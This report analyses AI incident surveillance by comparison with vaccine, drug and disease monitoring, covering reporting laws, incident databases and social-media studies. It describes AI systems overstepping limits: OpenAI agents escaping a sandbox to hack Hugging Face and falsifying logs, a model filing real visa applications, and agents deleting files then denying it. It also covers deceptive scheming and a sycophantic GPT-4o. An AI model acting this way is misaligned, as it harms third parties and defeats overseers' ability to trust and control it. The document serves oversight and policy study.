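RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how well passive reporting can work and how publicity can distort it. In trials before its approval in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants. CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later research estimated the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

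Fifteen reports were enough because VAERS covered the whole country and accepted reports of any harm. Nobody had to choose the right hospitals in advance or programme a computer to watch for bowel problems. The system was also cheap because doctors who were already treating the infants did most of the work. CDC learned from the reports what to investigate, though they did not prove that the vaccine was responsible. Other studies then measured the risk.

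By the end of 1999, VAERS held 98 confirmed cases of intussusception after RotaShield. Most of the reports arrived after doctors had stopped giving the vaccine, because news of the suspension alerted them to the link and they reported cases they had seen earlier.

Reports can also surge without a new hazard. In 2007, a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of Eltroxin, a thyroid tablet sold in New Zealand. The country's authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, but received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change (Faasse et al., *BMJ*, 2009). Tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets, and reports were most numerous where press and television coverage was heaviest.

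Something similar may have happened with AI in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that several more incidents at Anthropic and Meta had since become public, and that Reuters had linked OpenAI to the May hijacking of a German website. The July disclosure led companies and reporters to search for other incidents, and at least some of these had happened before it. The cluster of disclosures therefore does not show that models became more dangerous that summer.

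### Who must report AI incidents, and how soon

In December 2026, California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act are the only binding rules for frontier models. The others are voluntary or have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
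| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from having reason to believe it occurred; 24 hours, to police or a public safety body, for imminent risk | Not yet |
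| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents | The same bodies | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
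| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US federal key practices | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | Three federal agencies | No legal deadline | Voluntary, published October 2026 |

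The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is uncertain. Fischer and Presta say the law as a whole takes effect at the beginning of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that start on 1 January 2028. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July postponed Article 73, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

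The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company might be able to argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating. New York's wording, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, leaves less room for that argument because the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. Illinois uses the same test, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

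In the Medicare case from the previous section, OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, so a rule like New York's would probably have required a report by 15 August, almost four weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. But that report would have gone to a state office, not to the agency whose website the model had entered. SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell the affected organisation, unless that organisation is the appropriate authority to notify of an imminent danger.

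SB 53 also limits what others can learn from a report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymized annual summary. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, but another developer whose model has the same flaw could wait a year to read about it, and would then see only a summary.

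Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires developers to report that a model has broken out of its limits. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force then put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

### What counts as reportable

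SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

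A catastrophic risk is the foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. So only the deception clause can apply before harm has occurred.

The federal definitions cover much more. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists unauthorised messages and financial transactions among the uninstructed actions that can count as control incidents. It excludes actions caused by an attacker's hostile instructions to the agent. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

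Hoefer describes an episode that shows the gap between the two approaches. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, and the model used the live State Department website instead, where it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report because nobody was hurt, but Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident.

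Researchers have proposed definitions based on harm instead. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that caused real-world harm and events that could have but did not. Under this definition, the visa applications are at most a near miss. A definition based on control suits developers because they can tell from their logs that a model went beyond its task. Users and victims see the consequences but not the instructions, so a harm-based definition suits them better. It would also cover many incidents in which the model did exactly what a user asked, such as writing a convincing fraudulent message.

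### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models broke into live systems at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face could not tell whose models were responsible. OpenAI had records that could identify them, but it connected the attack to its own testing only days after the detection.

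At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

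KQED's explanation is that SB 53 covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's text is a little less clear. The exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and only to evaluations designed to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which is at least close to deceiving the developer's monitoring. A lawyer could therefore argue that most of the clause was satisfied. The officials' better argument is that the deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk. The law does not say how to judge this, and a break-in that hurt nobody is weak evidence of a danger to more than 50 people.

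New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would have made little difference, because both states use essentially the same definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, although it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta explain that the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, and arguably none of these occurred. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The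 AI Office judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

The incident fits the federal agencies' definition because agents went far beyond their task and affected another company. But the agencies published their practices three months after it happened, and following them is voluntary.

If the Californian officials have read their law correctly, its threshold is too high for surveillance. A doctor in the United States has to report a single human infection with a new influenza virus even if the patient has only a fever, because a mild case can warn of a serious epidemic. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after an AI incident has injured someone. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this argument. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed the law before the incident and asked for a stronger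 version in August. On 18 November, California's government recommended broader incident reporting as part of a package described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). This is still a proposal, and the existing threshold applies.

### Adverse event systems for AI

Researchers had proposed broader systems before the incidents of 2026. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended requiring reports of some incidents, accepting voluntary reports of the rest, giving citizens a separate channel to report, and creating an independent agency to investigate significant cases.

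Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), model AI incident reporting on adverse event reporting, the form of passive surveillance that regulators use for medicines and other products. They list six choices a designer must make: which events to report, what information to include, who reports, when, who receives the information, and which penalties or protections apply. They favour a two-tier system in which developers would have to report a narrow set of very severe events and anyone could voluntarily report less serious harms. They warn that if the compulsory tier is too broad or vague, companies may comply only superficially, and the authority may receive more poor-quality reports than it can use.

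SB 53 includes the narrow compulsory tier but only part of the voluntary one. It accepts critical incident reports from the public and encourages them for models below the frontier. But it has no category for less serious incidents involving frontier models, such as the visa applications or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to a few people. Reports of these incidents might reveal a new kind of failure early.

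The FDA collects reports of minor drug reactions without requiring urgent paperwork for each one. A manufacturer must report a reaction within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected. Most other reactions go into periodic reports, which are due quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. An AI developer could follow the same schedule, sending urgent reports of the worst incidents and a quarterly table of the rest, along with how much its models were used.

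Gailmard and colleagues doubt that American agencies have the staff to read the reports they receive. They point out that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, includes how the state sorts incident information among the early choices that will determine how well California manages AI risks. Cal OES may have received few reports so far, but a broader law would quickly test its capacity.

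### Reports from individual users

Developers and authorities can also learn about problems from the people who use a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began to complain online that it flattered them. In some conversations it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Its own tests had not identified the problem, and it noticed because many people posted about the same thing. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for a permanent system for collecting users' reports.

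Social media worked in this case because the failure was widespread and often funny. A model that gives bad advice only to people with a rare disease, or only in Tagalog, would not produce many popular posts. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a dedicated channel where users report individual experiences. An administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product or an outside body. For example, a hospital might collect doctors' complaints about software that writes up consultations and find that it makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. Dai and colleagues say that no such system for AI is in mainstream use.

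The existing incident databases do not do this job, because most of their entries are news events involving many different products. Dai and colleagues want many reports about one product, so that an analyst can see which failures recur. VAERS is their model, and drug safety agencies have a simple method for the analysis that does not require them to know how many people took a drug. They compare the mix of complaints about one product with the mix for all the others:

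proportional reporting ratio = share of reports about this product that mention the harm ÷ share of reports about other products that mention it

Suppose, using invented figures, that users file 2,000 reports about one model, of which 60 (3%) concern dangerous advice on medicines. Of 18,000 reports about other models, 180 (1%) concern the same problem, so the ratio is 3. Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, suggested investigating when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The model in this example would meet all three criteria.

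Publicity can raise or lower the ratio. If a newspaper story prompts another 100 people to report old complaints about the model's medical advice, medical reports rise from 3% to 7.6% of the model's total and the ratio rises to 7.6, although the model has not changed. If instead 4,000 people complain that the model has become too chatty, its 60 medical reports fall to 1% of the total and the ratio falls to 1, which removes the warning even though the same 60 people may have received dangerous advice. An analyst has to check when the reports arrived and what was in the news, and can repeat the calculation without the complaints about chattiness.

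### Near misses, investigations and the risk of too many reports

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, observes that the public learned of that year's incidents from developers, from companies their agents had breached, and from researchers and government evaluators, rather than through legal reporting systems. GovAI recommends that compulsory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep and require better ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Better tracing would help a victim like Hugging Face, which knew that an automated attacker had broken in but not that it came from OpenAI.

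Another recommendation is independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to examining the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. They reported a great deal about the agents' behaviour but could not examine when OpenAI should have noticed the problem. GovAI notes that EU law does not require an outside investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

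Gailmard and colleagues' warning about overly broad duties applies most strongly to near misses. The federal definition could include every time an agent tried to leave its test environment and a safeguard stopped it. OpenAI's review after the July incident covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If a developer did a billion runs a year and one in 100,000 contained a near miss, it would have 10,000 to report. An authority that received a separate form for each might well overlook the few that mattered.

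The number of user reports would depend on how readily people filed them. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 243 million Americans used chatbots weekly in December 2025. If one in 100,000 of them filed a report each week, an authority would receive about 126,000 a year, which about 18 full-time staff could read at 15 minutes each. If one in 1,000 did, the authority would need 1,800 staff. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation already receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so a specialised agency can handle the lower volume, but the higher one would require software to group similar complaints before anyone read them.

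Requiring a full report of every near miss could produce too many reports, but developers could still report serious near misses individually, for instance those in which only the last safeguard held, and send quarterly counts of the rest by type. The federal practices already call for organisations to set severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, which would give an authority a starting point for separating serious near misses from the others. The authority would need to set a common scale, because otherwise the developer with the most lenient scale would have the fewest serious near misses to report.

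## Monitoring news and social media for unreported incidents

Passive reporting works only if somebody decides to tell an authority. Many people who would never file a report will still talk to a journalist or complain online, and event-based surveillance uses those accounts. Health agencies have used it since the 1990s. Most public collections of AI incidents also start from news or social media, although few were designed to give early warning.

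### From a rumour to a verified event

Software or volunteers collect articles, posts and messages that mention disease. A filter discards irrelevant ones, such as a sports story about "World Cup fever". Many outlets cover the same outbreak, so the system removes or groups duplicates. An analyst reads what is left and judges whether it is unusual for that place and season. Finally, somebody verifies the report with local doctors, a laboratory or the health ministry. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on health threats that cross borders, WHO can ask a government to verify an unofficial report.

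Three well-known systems divide this work differently between people and software. ProMED (the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases) is an email service founded in 1994. Its expert moderators read tips and news stories and post the credible ones with comments. HealthMap, which researchers at Boston Children's Hospital started in 2006, automates most of the collection and filtering. Its sources include Google News, official alerts and ProMED. EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources), which WHO has led since 2017, combines several such systems, including HealthMap.

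On 30 December 2019, ProMED posted a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. EIOS picked up the post the next day, and WHO asked China for details on 1 January. A single message was enough to raise the alarm because an expert saw that it was odd. The alarm came before official notification, but weeks after the first known patients fell ill. The episode also shows why analysts have to trace each alarm to its origin, since one report that appears on ProMED, HealthMap and EIOS may look like three separate reports.

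### How well HealthMap and EIOS detect influenza

Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, tested HealthMap and EIOS on seasonal influenza in 24 countries. They treated FluNet, WHO's weekly count of laboratory-confirmed influenza cases, as the true record. They had six and a half years of HealthMap data, up to July 2019, and about two years of EIOS data, up to December 2019. Of HealthMap's 31,796 influenza reports, 9,012 were duplicates.

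The researchers used a statistical method to find the weeks when the level of each series changed. They dated the outbreaks in FluNet and the surges in news reports this way, then compared the two. They measured timeliness as the share of an outbreak still to come at the time of the alarm.

| Measure | HealthMap | EIOS |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity (outbreaks detected at any point) | 75% | 73% |
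| Average positive predictive value | 66% | 60% |
| Timeliness, lowest to highest country | 13% to 94% | 0% to 92% |
| Countries where it detected no outbreak within two weeks of the start | 12 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Across both systems, surges in news matched 175 of 238 outbreaks (74%), but the surge came within two weeks of the outbreak's start in only 22 cases (9% of all 238). In 15 countries, the typical EIOS alarm came when the outbreak was more than half over.

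HealthMap detected every outbreak in the United States but only 55% of those in India, where influenza has no clear season. Its sensitivity was higher in countries with a higher human development index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. Its alarms also came earlier where it had more reports. It collected few reports in 12 countries whose official languages it did not search, although the analysis did not identify language as a separate cause. EIOS did better farther from the equator, probably because winter epidemics stand out more clearly there. With only 24 countries, the researchers could not fully separate these influences, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

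This was a hard test for both systems because influenza comes every year, so newspapers have little reason to report its first week. The researchers also counted reports, whereas analysts at a health agency read them, and a count would have missed ProMED's message about Wuhan. Ganser and colleagues compare their results with an earlier evaluation by Barboza and colleagues, who used the rarer H5N1 bird flu. There, HealthMap detected 43% of outbreaks, on average 12 days before the official record, but only 12% of its alarms were real. Pooling six sources raised detection to 93% but lowered the share of real alarms to 7%, or about 13 false alarms for every real one. Event-based surveillance can therefore be early and broad if somebody has time to check many false alarms.

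### Two databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is the closest counterpart to ProMED. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group the reports about one event under a single incident number. In October 2025 the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, counts 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month, in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). He told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

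The AI Incident Database covers far more than frontier models. In September 2026, its front page featured incident 1697, in which a former California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That is a real harm, but it isn't evidence about whether chatbots or agents are becoming more dangerous.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on software, as HealthMap does. It draws on news stories, and an AI model writes the explanation of why each one counts as an incident or a hazard (something that could lead to an incident). Its definition of harm is broad. One entry classes a 5% cut in Barclays' workforce as an incident because the bank linked it to greater use of AI. Another covers an allegation by the company Icecat that OpenAI copied its product information. Both may interest a labour ministry or a court, but a safety team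 would have to remove such entries before counting incidents.

The monitor can also record news about incidents as a new incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry for a story about another organisation's monthly statistics. The entry counts more than 300 separate cases as one incident, and any of them that had already made the news could appear in the monitor twice.

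Information also flows from the databases back to the press. Abraham and colleagues describe an early 2026 blog post on the AI Incident Database's site that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a story whose headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". Such coverage may lead reporters to look for more cases, which the databases then collect.

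The delay before an incident reaches the press varies by subject. In the same researchers' data, it averaged 170 days for self-driving vehicles and 17 days for deepfakes after 2021. Half of those deepfake incidents appeared in the press within about a day.

### Press reports compared with California's collision records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check press reports against a fuller record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles. They say the comparison covers 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. Their percentages fit 85 months, so the error is probably in the dates.

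The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means the press-derived count accounts for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Late reporting does not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by two months, which gave the best fit, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

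The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement:

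kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about the phase in the official data from the phase in the press-derived data. This is partly because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the DMV series never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, so the two could not have matched in those months.

The two sources differed most clearly on Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the incident database, the average for the following six months rose because the suspension attracted coverage.

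The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because the two sources count different things. The DMV receives reports of minor scrapes that newspapers would not cover. The database's vehicle entries include incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, and a navigation app that sent drivers towards a wildfire. The low correlation shows that press reports cannot be used to track the number of collisions, but the researchers did not test whether the press misses serious ones.

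Abraham and colleagues still think that experts can use the database if they read the entries instead of counting them. To show how, they set aside the Tesla cases and focused on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of collisions depends mainly on how far the cars drive. From the entries, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say the two Cruise events correspond to important changes in the official record.

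This is a reasonable way to read the data, but weak evidence that a panel of experts would succeed. The researchers did the reading themselves, and they had already analysed the DMV figures and knew the industry's history. The dates they chose were six months and two months after the nearest changes in the official series, which came in December 2021 and August 2023. They also acknowledge that they detected changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. A better test would give the entries to specialists who had not seen the official record, though they would be hard to find for a subject as well known as robotaxis.

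### Deepfakes, where no official record exists

Nobody is obliged to report deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had nothing comparable to check their second case against. They took 296 deepfake incidents from the database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Using a statistical model, they estimated how many to expect each month based on the availability of deepfake software, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. They then looked for lasting changes in the gap between expected and actual numbers.

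The analysis found a break in March 2022. For the remaining 43 months, the adjusted level averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the average for the whole period and did not return to its earlier state. The average number of incidents rose from at most 0.3 a month before the break to 6.5 a month after it, although the raw count did not surge until 2023.

The March 2022 date for the break is less certain than it looks. The researchers measured exposure by the GitHub stars described earlier, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. When they repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, the break moved to February 2022. The same checks put it in September 2021 with the original 24-month half-life. The researchers link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023.

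The weak measure of exposure matters even more for the latest months. From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the whole period. A more detailed version of the analysis still puts the adjusted risk close to average, because the number of stars had also grown. If many of those stars came from curious programmers who never made a deepfake, the adjustment hides a real rise in harm, a possibility the researchers leave open.

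They also credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a statistically significant fall in risk. But they compared only the three months before the policy with the three months after, when the database was gaining about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so one or two incidents could have produced the result. Press reports of deepfake incidents did become much more common after 2022 and stayed common, but they cannot establish whether each use of the software became more harmful.

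### Collecting users' posts on X

Newspapers rarely cover an AI agent that deletes a programmer's files and then denies it, but programmers often post screenshots of such incidents. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected these posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's users or developers. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

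The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap AI model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including the screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, merged those about the same event, and excluded any tests they could identify.

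| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) are borderline. They scored 5, which means that scheming-related behaviour is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. The researchers did not routinely contact the people who posted. They consider shared chat links reliable, but screenshots can be faked.

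To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts, and the researchers compared nine AI models' ratings with theirs. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' combined score at 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that Opus is a better judge than an expert, because combining two people's scores cancels some of their individual errors. The researchers also chose Opus because it did best on these 52 posts, so it may do slightly worse on others.

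Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But companies released several new agents during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the increase came from greater use, changes in the models, or changes in users' willingness to post evidence.

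X also gives a skewed sample. Its users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably over-represented, while models used in hospitals, schools and government are under-represented. Employees may not be free to share what happened at work, and users who were successfully deceived would not know they had anything to post. However, the method finds incidents the press ignores. The researchers report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. Software could also collect posts within minutes, much sooner than any of the legal deadlines would require a report.

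The centre now runs this monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds the project, which still relies on posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the exact figures as 306 incidents in July 2026 and 158 in June. OpenAI also disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which may have prompted people to post about behaviour they would otherwise have ignored, just as news about Eltroxin prompted people in New Zealand to report side effects. A daily count for July, with the dates of both incidents and posts, would help to show how much of the rise followed the disclosure.

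### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, keeps a smaller and more detailed collection. By June 2026, its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. One AI model found some of the cases by searching public documents, and another graded each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people.

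| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 cases from public documents happened in real use, while the 18 from its own work happened in tests. METR chose those 18 from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, keeping the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. The number 44 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's large share also doesn't mean that its models are worse, since the company may publish more.

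In 25 of the 44 catalogued cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, its actions could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

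All of these collections are weakest at verification. A health ministry can send someone to test a patient, but an outsider who sees a worrying screenshot usually cannot obtain the full transcript. Even a well-documented public report may not identify the model, as in the Hugging Face case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. METR has since asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with access to the models and complete transcripts. An investigator with that access could trace a public complaint to the session behind it and check whether other users had the same problem.

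## Active surveillance: searching records for incidents nobody reported

Passive reporting and press monitoring both depend on somebody noticing an incident and talking about it. Active surveillance can find incidents that nobody noticed or reported, because it searches records made for other purposes, such as treating patients or testing software. The searchers also know how many records they have examined, which gives them a denominator for calculating incident rates. The drawbacks are the cost and the need for permission from the holders of the records.

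### Three American systems that look for cases

The Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network, known as FoodNet, began tracking infections from food in 1996 and covers about 16% of the American population. Staff in ten state health departments regularly contact local clinical laboratories to collect reports of confirmed infections, and they audit the laboratories' records for any that were not reported. Elsewhere, health departments mostly wait for laboratories to report infections.

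FoodNet has also estimated how many infections never reach a laboratory. Researchers asked people how often they saw a doctor when they had diarrhoea, asked doctors how often they sent off a stool sample, and asked laboratories which bacteria they tested for. In a 2004 study in *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, Voetsch and colleagues combined the answers and estimated that Americans had about 1.4 million *Salmonella* infections a year, roughly 40 for each laboratory-confirmed case. Similar surveys of users and deployers could replace the invented figures in the AI reporting chain described earlier.

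All this contact takes a lot of staff time. In July 2025, CDC cut the infections that FoodNet sites must track from eight to two because funding had not kept up with costs.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC set up in 1990 with several large healthcare organisations, searches electronic records instead of telephoning people. It links each patient's vaccinations to later diagnoses, so it can find a harm even if the doctor never suspected the vaccine. It proved valuable when two new rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, replaced RotaShield. VAERS received reports of intussusception after both. But unvaccinated infants develop the condition too, and doctors who remembered RotaShield were probably quick to report it, so the reports could not show whether the new vaccines carried the same risk.

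Weintraub and colleagues published the Datalink's results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. Six infants developed intussusception within a week of receiving Rotarix, out of 207,955 doses. The researchers expected 0.72 cases if the vaccine had no effect. They put the added risk at about 5 cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, roughly half that of RotaShield. For RotaTeq, they expected seven cases after 1.3 million doses and found eight, so they saw no added risk.

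The FDA's Sentinel programme did find an increased risk. Its partners, many of them health insurers, store their records in the same format, so they can all run the same code from the FDA and send back mainly counts. Yih and colleagues used this network to study a similar number of RotaTeq doses, also in 2014, but they analysed first doses separately. They found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses and no significant increase after later ones. Averaging over every dose can hide a risk this small, just as averaging over every use of an AI model could hide a failure.

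A search of records can also correct a false impression created by reports. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. The older drug, warfarin, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and seldom reported it. FDA staff used Sentinel's pilot version to compare the two drugs and found 1.6 cases of bleeding in the stomach or intestines per 100,000 days on dabigatran, compared with 3.5 on warfarin (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013).

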